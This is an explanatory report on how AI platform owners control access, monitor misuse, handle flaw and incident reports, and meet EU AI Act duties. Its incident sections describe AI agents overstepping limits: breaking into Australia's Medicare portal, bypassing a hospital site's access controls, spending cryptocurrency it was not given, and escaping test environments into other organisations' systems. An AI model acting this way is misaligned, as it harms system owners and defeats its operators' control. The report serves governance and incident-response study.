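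Developers would be better protected if the owner had to name the rule it says they broke, show the evidence and hear an appeal. Looser review would not protect them, because an owner that checks nothing in advance can still remove any app it likes. When the rejected app competes with one of the owner's products, people who don't work on that product should decide the appeal, and the owner should publish their reasons.

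## Access controls: who may use which capabilities

A platform owner controls what developers offer by reviewing their apps. It also has to decide who may use its models' most dangerous capabilities, because working attack code can help a company test its defences or help a criminal break through them. Filters work from the text of a request, and access controls add some information about who sent it. A customer usually encounters these access controls in the following order.

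| Control | Evidence the owner gets | Misuse it can stop | Misuse it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Email address, phone number, payment card, internet address | Casual abuse, simple bots | Abuse by people with spare or stolen details |
| Identity check | Identity document, employer | Bulk anonymous accounts | Abuse by real employees, or through stolen logins |
| Age check | Stated birth date, document, face scan or patterns of use | Some children's use of adult features | Use of a parent's account |
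| Usage terms | A promise | Misuse by firms with something to lose | Misuse by anyone willing to lie |
| Capability tier | Description of the customer's work and security | Public use of the riskiest abilities | Approved users going beyond their approved work |
| Rate limit | Number of requests | Mass attempts from one account | Attempts spread over many accounts |
| Monitoring | Conversations over time, links between accounts | Harmful projects made of harmless-looking messages | Work done on other systems |
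| Suspension and appeal | Record of the breach, customer's reply | Further use of that account | A new account, or another company's model |

### Registration, identity and age

Registration is easy to get around. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian propagandists whose accounts it banned in October 2026 had used VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from another country (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

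An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return, because they need a second convincing document. It doesn't show what a user intends to do. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form for security professionals (*Trusted Access for Cyber の申請* in the Japanese version) that it doesn't expect such checks to prevent all misuse.

Age is harder to check than identity because most owners don't want to ask every user for a document. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's million users are under 18, and that software that estimates age from conversations catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. The software would restrict 45,000 minors and 47,500 adults. The adults would then have to show a document or scan their faces to regain full access, which creates another sensitive record that can leak. An outside checking service can reduce that risk by telling the owner only that a user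 is an adult and then deleting the document.

Usage terms matter most to organisations that the owner could sue, such as universities, and won't deter a criminal using a false name. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer that gives false information is in material breach of its contract. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else brings a claim over prohibited use of the customer's login details.

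### Capability tiers and trusted access

A stricter filter blocks professionals along with criminals, and capability tiers are meant to separate them. Suppose professionals send 9,900 of 10,000 daily requests for attack code and criminals send the other 100. A platform owner that blocks every request wrongly blocks 9,900. If it instead verifies the professionals who send 80% of the legitimate requests and blocks everyone else, it wrongly blocks only 1,980, but it also lets through two harmful requests if criminals with false credentials send two of the 100. Whether this is better than blocking every request depends on how much damage one request can do.

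Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* are schemes of this kind for security work, and OpenAI has a similar one for biology.

| | Anthropic, security (October 2026) | OpenAI, security (June 2026) | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations; individuals for the lowest tier only | Organisations and individuals | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity, security work, security controls | Identity, intended use, trustworthiness | Identity, affiliation, research that fits the institution's mission |
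| What approval brings | Fewer blocks on work such as malware analysis | More precise safeguards; a specialised model needs further approval | OpenAI's main models for approved research |
| Use for customers | Separate approval required | Forbidden | Only for research in the approved application |
| Storage of data | Required by default, with exemptions | No automatic exemption | Depends on the main contract |

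Neither company needs to vet everyone who works on security. Anthropic lets any customer use its general models to review code, patch known faults and find vulnerabilities in the customer's own software. Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In a September email to one customer, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would keep blocking ransomware development regardless of a customer's status.

Many of the conditions are meant to keep approved access from falling into the wrong hands. Anthropic has given customers in its lowest tier, Defense Access, until December 15 to stop using API keys, which work like passwords and are easy to copy. Until then, the keys expire every seven days. OpenAI's biology customers must report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. On its form, OpenAI also asks them to attest to measures against rogue employees, such as regular reviews of who has access.

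OpenAI is more selective with GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would reserve the model for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security.

An owner can also withhold a new model from the general public altogether. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop, that Anthropic had paused its general releases because its misuse filters still fell short of the standard it thinks stronger models need. The pause delayed some launches.

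This pause is separate from the six-week delay that made the headlines. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), that delay applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model and is mainly meant to give the company time to secure its weights and improve alignment. The pause in releases is more relevant to misuse, and it costs Anthropic sales, which is some evidence that the company is sincere. But Anthropic chose the standard and will decide when its filters meet it. It could let others check that decision by publishing the pass mark and the test results when it resumes releases.

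### What an account shows that a message doesn't

Platform owners usually limit how many requests an approved customer can make. Testers of Anthropic's second-generation filters found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 198 days to make that many, but 100 accounts would need only two. Rate limits therefore work much better if accounts are hard to obtain. They also tend to apply to a whole account, so the insurer needs to set a limit for each of its own customers. Otherwise one person with a script could use up the assistant's allowance.

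Monitoring is more useful against patient users. The Russian accounts that OpenAI banned mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A request to tidy up a progress report breaks no rule, but together the reports described a fake research organisation in Latin America. They also described how the operators had posed as an education authority in Peru to trick schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis.

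Fake material was a minority of the Russians' work, so a filter that detected only propaganda would have missed most of what they did. OpenAI also had to compare the reports with outside evidence, because the operators had claimed credit for some events they had no part in.

The operators of the Iranian accounts invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Helping a freelancer polish and pitch an article is an ordinary use of a chatbot, but it looks very different when one operation writes as seven invented journalists and produces batches of political comments in English and Persian.

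The bans came late. Antoniuk reports that the articles OpenAI found span about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Banning the accounts didn't remove the articles, and one fake author's posts were still on the American site Daily Kos when NPR reported the story. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. More careful operators would write their reports without ChatGPT, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Some campaigns also run AI models on their own machines, where no company can monitor them. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* summarises another OpenAI report, on one such campaign.

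### Suspension and appeal

OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access it has granted. An owner needs to be able to act quickly, because an attacker with working access could do a lot of damage during a long hearing. An honest customer who loses access mid-experiment also needs a quick answer.

Both companies let customers contest a wrongful block. Anthropic has a form for this, and its staff review the block. OpenAI asks customers to send its support team the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Rejected applicants may have fewer options. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but being told the account was ineligible. Support staff said they had no way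 to escalate the case. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. This is one person's account and may reflect a bug, but an applicant can't correct a mistake without knowing the reason for the refusal.

Suspending a developer's account also affects users who did nothing wrong. If one customer uses the insurer's assistant to plan a fraud, closing the insurer's account would cut off every traveller who needs help that day.

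### When somebody else holds the account

The insurer could send a pseudonymous identifier with each request so that the model's owner can tell apart the people who use the assistant on the insurer's website. It would combine the customer's number with a secret key to produce a code that is always the same for that customer but means nothing to the owner. The owner could then link one person's requests across several weeks, block only that code and ask the insurer to investigate. The secret key is essential because, if the insurer made the codes from email addresses without one, the owner could run known addresses through the same formula and see which codes matched.

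Such codes don't reliably identify people, because a customer with three accounts gets three codes and a dishonest developer can invent them. The owner also can't recognise an attacker who moves from the insurer's assistant to another firm's app, because each firm uses a different key. Giving each person the same code in every app would solve that, but it would also let the owner see which people use a debt adviser, a fertility tracker and the insurer's assistant.

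Alternatively, the owner can make the developer responsible for checking and monitoring its own users. This works well for the insurer, which already knows its policyholders and would suffer if it lost its account. It works much less well for an anonymous developer, who can open a new account under another name, or for a reseller, which earns money on every request and so has a reason not to look closely. For ordinary apps, the two methods work best together, because the owner can use the codes to notice misuse, and the developer can match a code to a person and hear that person's side.

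Anthropic and OpenAI don't rely on either method alone for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI forbids approved security customers from passing their access on to anyone else. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff do security work for clients, provided the clients get only finished results, such as a report or repaired code, and not the model's raw output. In October it wasn't yet accepting applications for products that clients operate themselves.

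Cloud resellers create a similar problem. Anthropic asks applicants who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft to prove to it directly that they control the cloud account. On Google's agent platform, the customer must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with a special exemption. An owner that sells through resellers should settle account checks, data sharing and human review before it offers a risky model, because a reseller's systems may leave the owner unable to investigate a warning.

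### Downloadable weights and the time that restriction buys

None of these controls works on a model that someone has downloaded. The user needs no account, so the developer that trained the model can't see requests or suspend access.

Before anyone downloads a model, a hub can require users to log in and accept terms, test the upload before listing it, and refuse it if the uploader advertises it for abuse. The hub can also ban uploaders and warn other hubs about them. Once a model has been downloaded, removing it from the hub keeps it from casual users but not from anyone who already has a copy. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network.

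Restricting a hosted model therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates the delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on November 4. The gap keeps growing until a better open model appears.

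Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models for public tests, which would make open models look closer than they are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, an owner that restricts a model from the day it finishes training has more than three months before open models catch up.

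Three months helps if defenders use the time to find and fix faults. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations its strongest model for finding software vulnerabilities in April 2026 and announced wider access on August 21, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In four months, a browser maker can fix many faults and send the repairs to its users automatically, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment. Attackers with open models are also getting faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which one such model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

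Restricting access achieves much less in biology if nobody uses the delay to prepare, because laboratories, stockpiles and vaccine factories take years to build. Even so, a delay of a few months is worthwhile when the possible harm is so great. But that doesn't justify denying most scientists a capability indefinitely once anyone can download an equivalent.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

When an owner monitors accounts, its software and sometimes its staff read private conversations. The clues that pointed to the Russian operators, such as prompts in Russian sent through a VPN, would also fit a Russian dissident hiding from the police. The content of the reports was much better evidence. An owner can limit the intrusion by using connection details only to choose which accounts to examine more closely, and by banning users only when it has evidence of actual misuse.

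Verified customers give up more privacy than others. Security firms that join Anthropic's programme must normally let the company keep their data, which could include descriptions of unfixed faults that attackers could exploit if the data leaked. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, which would be a considerable improvement.

The conditions also favour large American institutions. OpenAI's example safeguards for biology customers include dividing sensitive duties among several people, which a two-person laboratory can hardly do. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, it limited the preview to US customers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research*. Anthropic reviews every new organisation in its top security tier with the US government and also considers whether a foreign government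 could force an applicant to hand over access. Such coercion is a real danger, but a scientist can do nothing about it except move to another country. Owners could reduce the disadvantage to small and foreign teams by letting a university or public laboratory vouch for them and supervise their work on its own secure systems.

Tiers also give an owner power over firms that compete with it. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own product, Claude Security, in August and said that partners' tools would follow. In October, other security companies still couldn't apply to build products on its less restricted models. Anthropic has a good reason for caution, since with such products it would again not know who was using its models, but the delay also helps its own sales. It could ease suspicion about its motives by publishing the conditions and a date for opening applications.

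Open weights put some limit on this power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that built its own speech models for the Māori language without asking any company's permission. A researcher whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open model that is a few months behind theirs. That will be good enough for many kinds of research, but it may not be for someone defending a network against an attacker who already has the newest model.

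## Reporting flaws and incidents across the platform

A platform owner can close an account or tighten a filter only after it learns of a problem, and outsiders often notice first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Such reports help only if they reach someone who can fix the cause.

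### Flaws, incidents and correction requests

A flaw is a weakness that has caused no known harm, such as a phrasing that would get the insurer's assistant to open another customer's file. An incident is an event in which a system harmed someone or came close to it, for example by showing a customer a stranger's hospital letter. A correction request comes from a person whom a model has described falsely. If the assistant wrongly tells the customer that the doctor who treated her in Madrid has lost her licence, the doctor may want a correction even though she has never used the assistant.

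| Report | Who usually notices | Who needs to know | Where the report tends to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Researcher or developer | Every owner and developer with the same weakness | At the first company to receive it |
| Incident | Customer, developer or the owner's monitors | Victims, the owner and sometimes a regulator | At the insurer, as an ordinary complaint |
| Correction request | The person described, often by chance | The owner of every model that repeats the falsehood | At a support desk that can't change the model |

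If the insurer itself settles a complaint about the missed connection, the owner never learns that the chatbot dropped a condition from a correct draft. Fifty developers might each treat one such complaint as an isolated mistake, and only the owner could see that all fifty had the same cause. The owner could put a reference number on every reply, so that a developer who forwards a complaint also identifies the model version and filters that produced the reply. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where, but that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

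Flaws in shared technology are harder to report, because no single company can fix them all. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that Alt Security found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so this doesn't prove that publicity speeds up repairs.

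### Correcting false statements about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, normally within a month. How well an owner can correct a falsehood about the doctor depends on where it came from. If the chatbot found it on a web page, the owner can block the page the same day. If it came from the model's weights, the owner cannot reliably edit a single fact, so it may filter out her name instead.

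In 2023, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. OpenAI later added a filter that made ChatGPT break off a reply rather than print his name. The filter stops the falsehood, but it also blocks true information and affects other people with the same name. The doctor would be better served if the chatbot fetched her entry in the medical register whenever someone asked about her.

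The doctor also needs a way to complain without an account, and an owner that takes her complaint seriously even when it can't immediately reproduce the answer. If the model makes the false statement in one reply out of 20, an employee who asks the question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). The owner should keep the question and repeat it with each new model. Persistent complaints may still fail, as Google failed to correct one false statement after receiving a legal letter. She would also have to write separately to every other company whose model repeats the claim.

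### A standard report for every affected company

Software companies have had about 30 years to work out how to handle flaws. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair before telling the public. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a similar process for AI models, including a public catalogue of flaws like the one for software vulnerabilities.

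In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a flaw-reporting system for general-purpose AI, with a standard report, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a body that passes each report to every affected provider. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a body could sort reports by tag. For example, Meta could subscribe to everything tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to everything tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

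FLARE-AI, a free reporting form, puts part of this into practice. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so a researcher who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models might have to describe it differently for each company. They found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors.

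The reporter first states on the new form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and chooses the recipients, and the software sends them all the same machine-readable report. It isn't designed for legally required reports to regulators, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

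Researchers also need protection because testing a safeguard can look like an attack. An owner might close a tester's account for breaking its terms, or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either to people who follow its testing rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of AI companies and found some form of safe harbour in 67% of those that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others.

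A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Someone who wants to test whether an insurer's assistant leaks claim files needs permission from both the insurer and the platform owner. The platform owner could solve this by requiring companies listed in its directory to offer a basic safe harbour. The rules would have to be strict about real customers' data, for example by requiring testers to use demo accounts and to stop as soon as they see a stranger's record.

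### What companies pay for

Of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied, 40% offered bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, but 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that also occur in ordinary software. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, compared with three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks and one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations.

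| Programme | What it rewards | Jailbreaks | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws, up to $172,000 | No | No |
| OpenAI, safety | Prompt injections that leak data, harmful acts by agents, ways around account bans | Only in occasional private campaigns | Not listed |
| Anthropic, model safety | Jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | Only universal ones that reveal detailed information on biological threats | No |
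| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws, up to $20,000 | No | No |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI's top security reward applies only to exceptional critical findings. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that Google excludes prompt injections from the program, though it encourages people to report both these and jailbreaks by other means.

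Companies have several reasons for these exclusions. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent fully. Meta objects to flaws that people can't reproduce consistently. Google's first reason doesn't hold for jailbreaks that help someone make biological weapons, because those can harm people other than the user. Excluding single hallucinations is more sensible, because anyone can find one in a few minutes, and paying for each would be very expensive and teach the company little.

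A report that shows a pattern of hallucinations is worth paying for, however. Suppose the insurer asks the chatbot 1,000 questions and shows that the rewording step drops a condition from 3% of the replies. The owner can reproduce that result and fix the step. OpenAI (2026) may reward reports of flaws outside its listed categories if the flaws lead directly to harm and have a specific fix, so such a report might qualify.

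OpenAI's safety programme also accepts reports of a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This spares staff from investigating flukes, but attackers don't need such a high rate. If an attacker sends a hidden instruction to 10,000 people's assistants and it works one time in ten, about 1,000 people could lose data. Under a better rule, researchers would report a measured success rate, and OpenAI would consider it together with the damage each success could do.

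Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts only approved applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy makes sense while the jailbreak works, but after the fix it mainly keeps other owners from learning that their models may have the same weakness. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page.

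### When the law requires a report

Several laws require companies to report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority |
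| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
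| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| GDPR | Whoever decides how the personal data is used | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data-protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high |

Article 73 probably doesn't apply to the insurer's assistant, because the AI Act's "high-risk" category covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not answering questions about travel cover. The EU has also postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Article 55 applies only to the most capable models and sets no fixed reporting deadline, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, though a voluntary EU code of practice suggests 2 to 15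 days.

Ordinary hallucinations trigger none of these duties. If the assistant wrongly told 2,000 customers that a missed connection was covered and each lost €400, the total loss would be €800,000, but no single loss would count as serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm that one model causes to many people is one incident or many. Until lawmakers settle this, a fault that causes large total losses can go unreported if each person loses only a little.

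These laws usually don't require owners to report jailbreaks or invalid training data either. An owner that discovers a universal jailbreak, or 250 poisoned documents in its training data, doesn't have to tell anyone unless serious harm follows, which the owner may never find out. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of a company that sees its model help someone with a weapon but can't see what that person does next. The main exception is California's clause on deceptive models, which doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

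The law covers leakage better than the other risks. If the assistant shows a hospital letter to the wrong customer, the insurer must normally inform the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If the fault was in the hosted model service, the platform owner must tell the insurer without undue delay. If the chatbot's own memory mixes up two users, the owner must itself report the breach. But the GDPR covers only personal data, so these duties would not apply to a leak of the insurer's confidential fraud checks.

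### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
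| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

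OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

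OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It sent the report at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon. OpenAI could also have telephoned the national cybersecurity agency. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, because its staff took that long to alert the officials who handle such incidents.

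Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

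None of the laws in the earlier table clearly required OpenAI to report this breach, because nobody died or was injured and OpenAI found no sign that personal data had leaked. Australia has few rules of its own on the subject. The survey of middle powers counted 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two concerned serious incidents.

A 72-hour deadline that started when OpenAI documented the breach would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks, to August 15, but it wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that. A law that sets deadlines should therefore also require companies to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation traffic and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

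### OpenAI's published cases

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaving agents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

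Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the total had reached 19 by October 16. Most of the cases date from May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

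These reports are unusually frank, and they include model output questioning whether the models had permission. They don't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides what to look for and what to publish. A company with no published cases doesn't necessarily have safer agents. OpenAI's report doesn't name the hospital website. That may protect the site if it is still vulnerable, but once it is secure, the people who rely on it should be able to find out what happened.

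### Warnings between companies

Public reports can warn other companies quickly. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of the model hub Hugging Face. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had not noticed these incidents at the time. It encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

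Companies also share information privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can exchange details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly they do so. A travel insurer isn't a member, so it learns of a problem only if its platform owner passes on the warning.

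In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports that Google and Meta did not sign and that the agreement sets no deadlines. A company could therefore wait 83 days to send an alert and still keep its promise. The signatories could make the agreement much more useful by agreeing on a deadline, a list of events that qualify and a contact in each country who can be reached at night.

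### What to share, and with whom

The main argument against wider sharing is that attackers can use a flaw report as instructions. A jailbreak is especially easy to copy because it may be only a few paragraphs of text, and the owner may never be able to fix it completely. But if only one owner knows of a jailbreak, an attacker who finds it independently can use it against all the other owners' systems.

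Different people should get different amounts of detail about a flaw. Owners whose models have it need the exact method of attack at once. The insurer needs to know which feature to switch off and which logs to check, but not the text of the attack. The public can have a general description once the flaw is repaired or a fixed period has passed, such as the 90 days many software researchers allow. The deadline stops an owner from keeping a flaw secret by leaving it unrepaired. If the attack gets a model to help with biological weapons, its exact text should stay private even after the public description is released.

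A central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not keeping the reports it sends, but it also doesn't check them. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that technology companies are receiving floods of poorly researched, AI-generated bug reports. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 reports would take one company about 333 hours to assess. If a form sent all 1,000 to ten companies, the total would be more than 3,300 hours, mostly spent on the same bad reports. A coordinating body with its own staff could check each report once, though it would need secure systems and steady funding.

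Trade secrets are a weaker reason not to report flaws. A company can give a useful warning by describing which product failed, what it did, how to reproduce the failure and whom it may have harmed, without revealing the model's weights, its training data or the design of its filters. OpenAI's 19 reports describe serious failures without giving competitors the means to copy its models. A company may worry more about embarrassment or lawsuits. A regulator can reduce that worry by keeping early reports confidential, but the people whose data leaked should still hear about it promptly.

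## What statutes and courts require of platform owners

Duties to report incidents apply only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, the owner of a general-purpose model also has duties before other firms build on it. But the Act provides no compensation for customers who receive false answers. They have to rely on older laws on negligence, contract, defamation and product liability, which courts in several countries have begun to apply to chatbots.

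### What model owners must document and tell developers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the owner of a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. The information for these firms must give them "a good understanding" of what the model can and can't do. An annex sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

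The annex doesn't mention error rates. The insurer can find out how many pages of policy text the model can process at once, but not how often it omits a condition when summarising them. The insurer could argue that nobody can understand a model's limits without such a figure, and the wording of Article 53 allows that argument.

Article 55 also requires owners of models with "systemic risk" to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An owner that publishes a model's weights under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation or the information for developers, unless the model carries systemic risk.

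A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. It includes a standard documentation form and normally gives owners 14 days to answer a developer's request for more information. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) states that owners that follow the code are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

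That chapter lists four systemic risks that owners must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It therefore deals much more with jailbreaks that help people build weapons than with false answers to travellers.

A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, with its own duties under Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 3,000 past replies of 500 tokens each, and runs through them three times. That is 4.5 million tokens, which would take about 2.7 × 10^18 operations by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

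operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10¹¹ × 4.5 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁸

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the insurer would have to do more than a million times as much fine-tuning to cross the threshold. (California's training-data law, by contrast, can apply to ordinary fine-tuning.) The insurer still counts as the provider of an AI system because it offers the assistant under its own name.

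### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026 through its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, information for developers, copyright policy, training summary | Owners of general-purpose models | In force for new models since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 |
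| Testing, risk reduction, security | Owners of models with systemic risk | The same |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Firms that provide chatbots | In force since August 2026 |
| Risk management, accuracy and human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

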